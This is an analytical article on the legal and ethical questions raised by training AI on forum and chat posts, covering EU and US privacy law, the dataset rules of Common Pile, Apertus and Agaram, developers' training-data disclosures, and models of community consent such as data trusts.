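Meta and X can notify the people whose posts they use because those people have accounts with them, but a company that scrapes an independent forum usually can't. In *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), the CNIL says that scraping isn't prohibited as such but that its lawfulness depends on the case. The guidance is the CNIL's interpretation of the GDPR, not a new law, but it is unusually specific. The table combines the CNIL's consultation reply with Hogan Lovells' summary.

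| What the developer should do | Status |
|---|---|
| Decide in advance what to collect | Required |
| Delete irrelevant personal data on finding it | Required |
| Leave out sites that object through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs | Required |
| Leave out types of site whose sensitive data, or data about minors, it can't filter out | Required |
| Leave out sites whose terms of use forbid scraping | Recommended, but required if the terms bind the developer by contract |
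| Keep a list of sites to avoid by default, such as health forums | Recommended |
| Collect only what people can read without an account | Recommended |

Only the recommendations mention health forums by name. But under the required measures, a developer would probably still have to avoid all of nordlys74's back-surgery forum, because removing every mention of health would leave almost nothing.

The rule on robots.txt gives the file much more force than the New York court did in the Ziff Davis case. The CNIL considers the file so widely used and so clear that nobody can reasonably expect a crawler to ignore it. A volunteer who runs a small forum can therefore strengthen its members' legal position by editing the file. But in *How to prevent data extraction bots from collecting publicly available data*, the CNIL's technology lab calls such methods fallible and unsuitable for protecting personal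 data.

The CNIL hoped to create a public register of organisations that scrape the web for AI training, where people could start looking for who had collected their posts. Many of the companies that would have been listed objected, and the CNIL suspended the plan because it expected few to sign up. In April 2025, the EDPB (2025) still listed EU-wide guidance on scraping as future work.

### The digital omnibus

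In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of changes to the EU's digital laws, known as the digital omnibus. Three of them would affect training on public posts:

- Article 88c would state that developers can rely on legitimate interests to train and run AI.
- Article 9(2)(k) would create an exception for sensitive data that gets into AI training incidentally.
- A new definition would mean that pseudonymised data isn't personal data for an organisation that has no means of identifying the people in it.

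None of these changes appears to have become law by early December 2026. In February, the EDPB and the EU's own data protection supervisor opposed the new definition and called the legitimate-interests clause unnecessary, according to the slides *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*. The member states opposed Article 88c in April, and a compromise text of 10 June deleted it, according to iubenda's *Parliament adopts the AI Omnibus*. The European Parliament was still working out its position in June and did not expect a study of the privacy changes until October. The AI Omnibus is a separate law that postpones parts of the EU's AI Act.

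After the rejection of Article 88c, developers can still rely on legitimate interests under existing law, as Meta did in Cologne, but must still pass the same test. The rejection is therefore not the ban that Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* suggests. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the article would have clarified the law without transforming it. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) supports adopting both articles and criticizes the member states' changes to the package.

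The other two changes would matter more. Under one, a company that had collected nordlys74's painkiller post by accident would no longer have to argue that she had manifestly made it public. Under the other, someone who downloaded the Discord archive, with its coded usernames, might claim that it contained no personal data because he couldn't identify anyone. That claim has become harder to believe since Lermen and colleagues tested AI agents on similar text.

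### Public information in American law

The United States has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR, and state privacy laws mostly exclude publicly available information. California's law, for example, excludes information that a business reasonably believes the person has lawfully made available to the general public. It also excludes what someone tells another person without restricting it to a particular audience.

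Under a law of this kind, a company would hardly need to think about purpose, necessity or balance before copying nordlys74's post from an open forum, because the law would not cover any of it, even the part about her health. If she had written it in an invitation-only group, she could argue that the law applied because she had restricted her audience. The American rule depends mostly on who could read a post, while the European test also depends on what the writer expected and what the post reveals.

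### Children's posts

Children use many of the sites that developers copy, and they are less likely than adults to understand what may happen to their posts. In February 2026 the UK's Information Commissioner's Office fined Reddit £14,472,500 over children's data, the largest such penalty against a forum company so far (*Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children’s privacy failures*, 2026). The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU.

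The fine was for Reddit's handling of children's data, not for AI training. Reddit's terms barred children under 13, but it had no measures to check users' ages until July 2025. The ICO estimated that a large number of under-13s were using the site, and found that Reddit had no lawful basis for processing their personal information. Reddit also hadn't assessed the risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed teenagers to join. The ICO isn't satisfied with the new checks, since Reddit asks most people only to state their age. Reddit appealed to a tribunal, according to an update of 1 April.

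If the decision stands, it could still create legal problems for Reddit's AI licences. If Reddit had no lawful basis for holding a ten-year-old's posts, it probably had none for selling access to them. The ICO didn't raise this, and neither Google nor OpenAI could easily identify these posts, because Reddit didn't know which users were children.

Regulators elsewhere have dealt with children's data and AI training more directly. The CNIL's guidance requires developers to avoid sites used mainly by minors if they can't filter out the children's data, which seems to rule out many Discord servers about Minecraft and Roblox. The Cologne court, by contrast, accepted that some information about minors would end up in Meta's training data. In the United States, children's privacy is one of the few areas of privacy with its own federal law. When the Federal Trade Commission updated the rules under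 that law in 2025, it said that covered websites need a parent's separate consent before giving a child's personal information to another company for training AI. The rules protect only children under 13, and apply only to sites that are aimed at them or whose operators know that they use the site.

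## How data governance practices compare

European law gives developers wide discretion over which forum posts to train on. Most commercial developers don't disclose these decisions, but three open projects have published their rules for including text.

### Three rules for admitting text

*The Common Pile v0.1* has the strictest rule. Its builders accepted only text that is in the public domain or has a licence letting anyone use, change and share it for any purpose, which excluded licences that forbid commercial use. Some community text qualified, including Stack Exchange, discussions attached to code projects on GitHub, and logs of the chat channels for Ubuntu, a free operating system. Ubuntu's organisers have archived those channels since 2004 and put the logs in the public domain.

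The builders also asked whether the person who attached a licence had the right to do so. They use the term "license laundering" for republishing someone else's work under a licence that only the work's owner could grant. Partly for this reason, they left out a ready-made collection of posts from the technology forum Hacker News.

The Common Pile v0.1 tests its dataset of openly licensed text by training two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. Comma did about as well overall as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which Meta had trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computing. Comma was better at coding but worse on HellaSwag and PIQA, two tests of everyday common sense. The dataset has little writing about hobbies, sport and personal life, so the lack of forums and blogs may explain the lower common-sense scores. But the training sets differed in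 many other ways, and the Llama models date from 2023. The comparison shows that openly licensed text can produce a decent small model, but it is much weaker evidence of how leaving out Reddit affects a model.

Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss public institutions, applies opt-outs retroactively. The team started with FineWeb and FineWeb-2, two collections of cleaned-up web pages, and removed pages from websites that block well-known AI crawlers in robots.txt, even if the pages were crawled before the block (*Apertus*, 2025). Suppose Common Crawl copied the heat pump forum in 2016, 2019 and 2022, and the administrator first blocked AI crawlers in 2024. Normally the block would affect only later crawls. The Apertus rule removes all three copies, including any posts that members have since deleted.

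The team kept this rule for its next version. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) acknowledges that the check fails if a dataset records only the address where a file is hosted. If nordlys74 posted a photo of her frozen outdoor unit through an image-hosting service, the software would check the image host's preferences and miss the forum's.

In 2025, Dongyang Fan and colleagues, some of whom also worked on Apertus, measured how such opt-outs affect model performance. They trained models of 1.5 billion parameters with and without data from websites that had objected by January 2025. The models had nearly the same general knowledge, though excluding major publishers made them worse at specialised subjects such as biomedicine. The general-knowledge result is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to obey robots.txt, but it doesn't show how well the models held a conversation, and the effect of opt-outs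 could grow as more sites object.

Agaram, a model for Tamil speakers, had a much looser rule. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) report in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B* that they originally reviewed how each dataset had been produced. For the new model, any dataset that someone had uploaded to Hugging Face with an open licence was eligible, and how the uploader had obtained the text was "not a criterion". They made an exception for six datasets that NVIDIA distributes under its own agreement, and excluded the tests they would use to grade the model.

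This rule initially excluded blogs, classical texts and scanned books that the team had gathered itself, although the team knew more about where these came from than about most of the datasets it admitted. The team later added back the readable part, about 0.9 billion tokens.

A small team would understandably want a simple rule. Kumaresan and colleagues built two models for about $13,900 in computing credits and paid services, and Tamil has few open datasets. Informal typed Tamil is especially scarce. Many people write Tamil in Latin letters, often mixed with English, but humans wrote only about 20 million of the 1.35 billion tokens of this kind in the training run. Machine translation and another language model produced the rest. A large export of Tamil group chats would have given the team the everyday human writing it lacked.

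The team did ask for consent when it collected conversations itself. During a four-day public trial, it stored 534 messages from visitors who had ticked a consent box. Asking was easy because the visitors were already on the team's page.

### How a forbidden copy gets an open licence

Nothing suggests that Agaram contains messages copied from Discord or Telegram against their rules, and its main Tamil sources are well-known collections of web text. But its admission rule would not keep such messages out, as this invented chain shows:

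1. A member of a heat pump owners' Discord server uses a program to control his account and copies 80,000 messages, which Discord forbids.
2. He uploads them to Hugging Face as "home-heating-chat" and labels them CC BY, a licence that allows any use if people credit the source. He didn't write most of the messages and asked nobody.
3. Someone else merges his file with 40 others into "everyday-dialogues", and writes on its page that every source has an open licence.
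4. A developer who follows Agaram's rule finds "everyday-dialogues", confirms that it has an open licence, and trains a model on it.
5. The developer releases the model and describes its training data as openly licensed.

The licence was never valid for nordlys74's messages, because only she could grant it, and repeating the label doesn't make it valid. Everyone after the second step may still be acting in good faith, and the statement in the third step is true if it refers only to the labels.

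A takedown might not help her much either. If Hugging Face removed the original file, her messages would still be in the merged one. Real web collections overlap similarly. Kumaresan and colleagues found that 44% of the characters in one large collection, CulturaX, were in groups of near-copies that also contained pages from another, OSCAR. Removing a page from one would often leave a copy in the other.

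A builder following the Common Pile's rule would probably stop the chain at the fourth step by asking who wrote the messages and who licensed them. This takes time, so a small team could instead reject any collection of conversations whose page doesn't name the original platform and explain how the publisher got the text. Some uploaders would lie, but the requirement would make careless ones notice the problem.

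### What large developers disclose

The European Union's AI Act now requires anyone who releases a general-purpose model there to publish a summary of its training content. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers must use a form to report the names of crawlers, the period of collection and the top 10% of domains scraped. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Developers have until August 2027 to provide summaries for models on the market before August 2025.

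A list like that would be useful to Reddit users, since a site that large would almost certainly appear on it if the developer had crawled it. A forum with sixty members might be left out even if it had been crawled. The three largest American developers of general-purpose models haven't provided a list.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists "community and general-interest sites" among the most relevant sources. This category could include Reddit, a heat pump forum, both or neither. OpenAI names only one dataset, Common Crawl. When asked whether it had signed commercial licences with rightsholders, it ticked "Other" and wrote about "broad partnerships". The summary doesn't mention Reddit, although the two companies announced a deal in 2024.

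OpenAI names one crawler, GPTBot, and gives the collection period as approximately March 2013 to May 2026. But the company was founded in December 2015, so someone else must have collected the earliest material.

OpenAI writes that when it uses public web datasets, it also looks for robots.txt rules aimed at GPTBot, where those signals are available. If it does this the way Apertus does, a forum administrator who blocks GPTBot might also keep the forum's old Common Crawl pages out of future OpenAI models. Outsiders can't check this because they don't know which domains remain in the datasets after filtering.

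Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists technical documentation, open-source software, text-based reference sites, document-sharing sites and maths sites. In the space for the most relevant domain names, it adds that "Top-level domains such as .com, .org, and .net are included", which covers much of the web. Anthropic confirms that it has commercial licences but names none. Reddit is suing Anthropic over the alleged scraping of posts, but the summary doesn't mention forums, so readers can't tell from it whether Anthropic used any forum posts.

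Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) covers Gemini 3 Pro and models based on it. Google describes the most relevant domains as educational, government, legal and research websites. This description does not mention Google's licence with Reddit.

From all this, nordlys74 would learn the names of two crawlers, GPTBot and ClaudeBot, which she could ask her forum's administrator to block. She would also learn that OpenAI and Anthropic both used Common Crawl, whose public index lets anyone look up a website. But even if she found the heat pump forum there, she couldn't tell whether it had entered either model. Most developers don't specify which version of Common Crawl they used, as the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) points out. The lab, at Trinity College Dublin, also found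 that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled.

By early December 2026 the lab had found 80 summaries and judged that another 46 models should have one. It grades them for transparency and for usefulness to people trying to exercise their rights, using a method from Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*. These grades come from the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*:

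| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Apertus | A | A+ |
| Apertus 1.5 | B+ | A+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra | C+ | D+ |
| Claude Opus 5 | C | D+ |

Apertus's publicly funded developers have far less money than Google, so the cost of filling in the form can't explain the gap. Commercial secrecy probably explains more, and the Commission designed the form partly to protect trade secrets. A company facing lawsuits over its data also has little reason to volunteer details.

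The EU's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Euractiv's *EXCLUSIF : L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked more than 30 companies about copyright and contacted developers that hadn't published a summary. No company appears to have been fined yet for a missing or vague summary.

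California's law, AB 2013, requires much less. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI for public use in the state have had to publish "high-level" information about their training data. The law does not define that term and contains no compliance mechanism, according to Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025). Mondaq reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google published disclosures on time, while xAI sued the state's attorney general over the law.

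OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is a few paragraphs long and names no dataset, website or partner. OpenAI acknowledges that "some of our data may include personal information". It also says it first used its datasets to develop systems in 2021, although it had released GPT-2 two years earlier. Perhaps it was counting only systems the law covers, which are those released since 2022.

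According to the same page, users can ask OpenAI to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. That could protect nordlys74 from a stranger who asks ChatGPT about her back, but it doesn't remove her post from the training set. She might get more help from Anthropic's separate policy on how its training may involve personal data about people who don't use its products, and what privacy rights they may have.

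Short disclosures could become normal. The law firm Goodwin (2026) expects many developers to copy the approach of OpenAI and Anthropic. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), by Stanford researchers, compares data transparency policies to nutrition labels and argues that lawmakers have paid too little attention to research on which disclosures work.

Better lists of sources would still leave out the decisions that shape a training set. Orr (2026) argues in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* that accountability also depends on knowing developers' practices, standards and reasons. Dolma's builders, for example, published their minimum score and length for comments, so a Reddit user can work out whether a particular comment was likely to be included. They couldn't tell that from a list that only named "reddit.com".

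### The practices side by side

The table compares the platforms, archives and builders. "Neither" means the people who wrote the text had no documented chance to agree or refuse before it was used.

| | Who gives permission | Opt-in or opt-out | Payment | Deletions | Masking | Who may have the text | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Reddit, under its user agreement | Neither, for public posts | Licensees pay Reddit | Licensees must respect them | Licence from users includes usernames | Licensees; others within API limits | Contracts and lawsuits |
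| Discord | Discord, for AI training | Neither promised | No licence announced | Developers must delete on request | Bans re-identifying disguised users | App developers, for their app's function | Account bans |
| Telegram | Every relevant user | Opt-in | None required | Consent must continue; effect on trained models unstated | No rule for AI data | App developers, as needed; AI use only with consent | Loss of API access |
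| Discord Unveiled | Researchers relied on open servers | Neither | Free | Later deletions don't reach copies | Usernames coded, message text mostly unchanged | Anyone, until downloads stopped | Little control over copies |
| TeraGram | Researchers relied on public chats | Neither | Free | Later deletions don't reach copies | Account names coded, names in text remain | Researchers on request; metadata open to all | Team decides who gets text |
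| Common Pile | Copyright owner, through an open licence | Opt-in to reuse, rarely to AI in particular | Free | Later deletions don't reach copies | Licences often require credit | Anyone | Builders check licences |
| Apertus | Website operator, through robots.txt | Opt-out for whole sites | Free | Site objections also remove older crawls | Email addresses and similar details masked | Anyone can get the source collections | Builders filter the data |
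| Agaram | Dataset publisher, through a licence label | Neither | Free | Depends on source dataset | Depends on source dataset | Mostly public datasets | Builders check the label |

Of the cases compared, only Telegram requires each writer's permission specifically for AI use. The Common Pile comes closest to that standard, since Stack Exchange users at least chose to post under an open licence. In the other cases, someone else consents on the writer's behalf: a company, a website's administrator, a research team or a stranger who uploaded a file. Of these, the stranger is the least able to know what members would accept and the easiest to get permission from.

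Stricter rules don't necessarily protect people better. Telegram requires the most consent but can do little about an archive that people have already downloaded. Reddit requires no consent beyond the agreement users accept when they join, but it can afford to sue companies that copy their posts. The Apertus team had only robots.txt, a text file that anyone can ignore, and applied it to its own data more thoroughly than the file required.

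Deletion works best when a developer keeps a live connection to the source. Reddit can notify a licensee about a single post. The Apertus developers can't track single posts this way, but they remove a whole site's old pages when the site objects. A developer could do both by checking for deleted posts and new objections each time it prepares a training set. This would take a lot of work for the whole web but fairly little for a few large forums. Neither method changes a model that has already finished training.

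The Apertus team's 2025 notes for users describe a partial answer to that last problem. People can ask for their personal details to be deleted, and every six months everyone who runs the model is supposed to download an updated filter that removes those details from its answers. No filter was ready when the model was released, and nothing forces people who run their own copies to install one. If they all did, the filter would spread a deletion much further than an archive can.

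Stack Exchange's licence requires people to credit the writer, so a builder who removes every username for privacy may break it. On the back-surgery forum, however, usernames should be removed. A single policy for all community text, however strict, will therefore be wrong for one of them.

Only Reddit's arrangement brings in much money, and none of it goes to the writers. The free sources are limited by their size. The Common Pile's eight terabytes come to roughly two trillion tokens, at four characters per token, while OpenAI and Anthropic each report using more than 10 trillion. A developer following the Common Pile's rule at that scale would have to repeat the text many times, find much more of it or generate the rest.

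### Preferences that software can read

Robots.txt was designed for crawlers in general, so website operators who want to refuse AI training have to block particular crawlers by name. *Consent in Crisis*, a 2024 audit by Shayne Longpre and others, found that many had begun to do so. Within a year, robots.txt had fully restricted at least 5% of the text in C4, a widely used web collection, and at least 28% of the text from its most important, actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4, so many sites had terms that prohibited uses their robots.txt files still allowed.

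Robots.txt files also let sites make few distinctions between uses of their pages. Google offers a separate setting, Google-Extended, that controls both whether Gemini models can train on a site's pages and whether the Gemini app can use them for grounding, which means looking them up to answer a question. A forum therefore can't use the setting to allow lookups while refusing training. Since 2025 an IETF working group has been developing a common vocabulary that would let sites state these preferences separately.

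Other tools have had less success. In May 2024, OpenAI announced that it was building Media Manager, a tool for creators to say how they wanted AI companies to use their work. It planned to have the tool in place by 2025 but missed that date. Bluesky's proposed setting would be more precise than robots.txt because each user could state a preference, but scrapers could ignore it, as they can ignore robots.txt.

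Apertus is the best evidence that such preferences can work, since its developers applied them retrospectively and Fan's tests found little loss in performance. But preferences work only if they stay with the text. A chat export has no robots.txt file, and "home-heating-chat" would be covered only by the preferences of Hugging Face's website, if any. Storing the writer's preference in the same record as each message would help. Someone could still remove it, but a careful developer could then refuse any collection of conversations that lacked it.

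### Consent from a whole community

Members of the fan-fiction server voted unanimously to let Margheim study it, which shows that a small group can decide together. Ubuntu's chat channels instead have a rule about publication that is in place before anyone posts. The rule is simple and covers everyone, but someone who urgently needs help with a broken computer may accept it without much thought.

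Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has tried community control on a larger scale. In 2018 it invited people to read phrases aloud in Māori so that it could build speech recognition software. About 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours in ten days. The broadcaster kept control of the recordings, refused to sell them to outside companies, and wrote a licence requiring that any use benefit Māori people. The software worked well enough for the broadcaster to transcribe its own archives. But these contributors were making new recordings for a purpose they knew, whereas a forum would be asking members for permission to use conversations they had years ago for other reasons.

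Disagreement over consent is harder to handle in conversations than in recordings of one person. Suppose the sixty members of the back-surgery forum vote 45 to 15 in favour of training. If the majority decides, fifteen people have their medical histories used against their wishes. If each person can refuse, the forum could remove the posts of those fifteen, but if each thread had five randomly chosen members, about 78% of threads would then be missing posts.

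A forum could avoid much of this by opening a separate section where members know from the start that developers may train on what they write. The heat pump owners might well agree to that. No large existing forum appears to have voted on whether developers may train on its whole archive, and many of the people who wrote the messages would have left before such a vote.

### Access in tiers

TeraGram makes its metadata public but shares messages only on request. This keeps casual readers from reading the messages, but the protection depends on who approves requests and what the researchers promise.

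The BigCode project set different conditions for The Stack, a large collection of openly licensed computer code it released in 2022. Programmers could check whether the collection included their work and ask for its removal. To download the collection, developers had to agree to switch to the newest version, so that removals would reach them. BigCode honoured the removals when it trained its own model, StarCoder. It couldn't ensure that every other developer deleted the old version, but it required them to, whereas Discord Unveiled had no such requirement.

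Crisis Text Line, an American charity that counsels people by text message, shows how a gatekeeper can lose people's trust even when it shares data only with an approved recipient. It gave anonymised versions of extremely sensitive private conversations to Loris, a company it had set up to sell customer-service software. The charity said its users had agreed to its terms, but people who had written in about suicide had never imagined that such a company would receive their messages. After Politico reported the arrangement in January 2022, there was an outcry, and within days the charity stopped sharing the data and asked Loris to delete what it had.

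A stricter arrangement would keep the text on the archive's own computers and let outsiders run approved programs there. Researchers in England already study patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. This would work for counting how often moderators delete posts, but less well for training models, because the finished model is taken off the archive's computers and may have memorised some of the text.

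### Data trusts

A data trust would put people's data under independent trustees with a legal duty to act in those people's interests. The trustees could negotiate with developers, refuse some uses and share out any payment. Britain's Open Data Institute ran three pilots in 2018 and 2019, on the illegal wildlife trade, food waste and city data. The pilots produced advice on how to design a trust, but none dealt with forum posts.

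The closest attempt at a data trust for Reddit text came from a company called Vana in April 2024. Reddit lets people download a copy of their own posts, comments and votes. Vana invited them to upload those copies to a shared pool, the Reddit Data DAO. Members would vote on who could train on the data, and they would share the proceeds. Vana said more than 140,000 people had joined. The DAO was legally quite different from a trust, because voting members ran it and no trustee had a duty to protect them.

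The idea is legally sound in one respect, since Reddit's licence from its users is non-exclusive. Reddit still accused Vana of exploiting its export system and banned the subreddit where people discussed the project. No large AI developer appears to have bought the data. Reddit could offer Google billions of posts with every reply in place, while a member's export contains only what that member wrote. If kvist uploaded his advice about the defrost sensor, a developer would get a long answer without the question.
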